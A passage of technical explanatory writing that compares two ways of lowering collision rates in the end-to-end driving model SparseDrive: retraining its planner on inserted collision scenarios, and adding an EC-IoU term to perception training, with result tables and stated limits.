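Engineers can also keep one part of an end-to-end model fixed, retrain another and compare the collision rates. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) produced the improved SparseDrive result this way in *CriticalScenes*. They inserted vehicles on a collision course into reconstructed nuScenes scenes and computed a path that avoided each one. They then trained SparseDrive's planning part on 100 of these scenarios mixed with ordinary driving, and kept its image-processing, detection and map parts frozen.

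In one experiment, researchers added nine evasive path shapes to the 18 basic ones that SparseDrive normally chooses among. Without retraining, the additions raised the NeuroNCAP collision rate from 52.7% to 57.0%, but with retraining the rate fell to 28.2%. The perception part was frozen during retraining, so better planning must account for nearly all of the reduction. Detection of the threatening vehicle still rose from 93.5% to 96.7%, perhaps because the retrained model drove differently, which changed its views of the vehicle.

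The remaining 28.2% can't simply be attributed to perception, because the retrained planner is far from ideal. Theocharous and colleagues also used the version from the second of five training rounds because it did best in closed-loop driving, so the figure may be slightly optimistic. The same approach reduced UniAD's collision rate only from 66.7% to 65.2%.

Liao and colleagues instead changed perception training by adding an EC-IoU term to the part of SparseDrive's training that rewards accurate object boxes. They left the other training goals unchanged. The table gives averages over ten training runs for each version.

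| Training of the perception part | Planned paths that collide | NDS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.111% | 52.43% |
| With EC-IoU, moderate weighting (α = 2) | 0.086% | 51.68% |
| With EC-IoU, strong weighting (α = 4) | 0.078% | 51.46% |

The strong weighting produced the drop of nearly 30% mentioned earlier, while ordinary detection accuracy fell slightly, so better detection in general is unlikely to explain the improvement. More plausibly, Liao and colleagues shifted the remaining errors to places where they do less harm.

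This is the most direct evidence that perception training affects the safety of an end-to-end model's plans, but it has two limits. All parts of SparseDrive were trained together, so the new term may also have changed the planning part through shared features. The collision rates come from planned paths on nuScenes recordings, and the improvement is about three fewer collisions per 10,000 plans. A closed-loop comparison would show whether the improvement holds when the vehicle acts on those plans.
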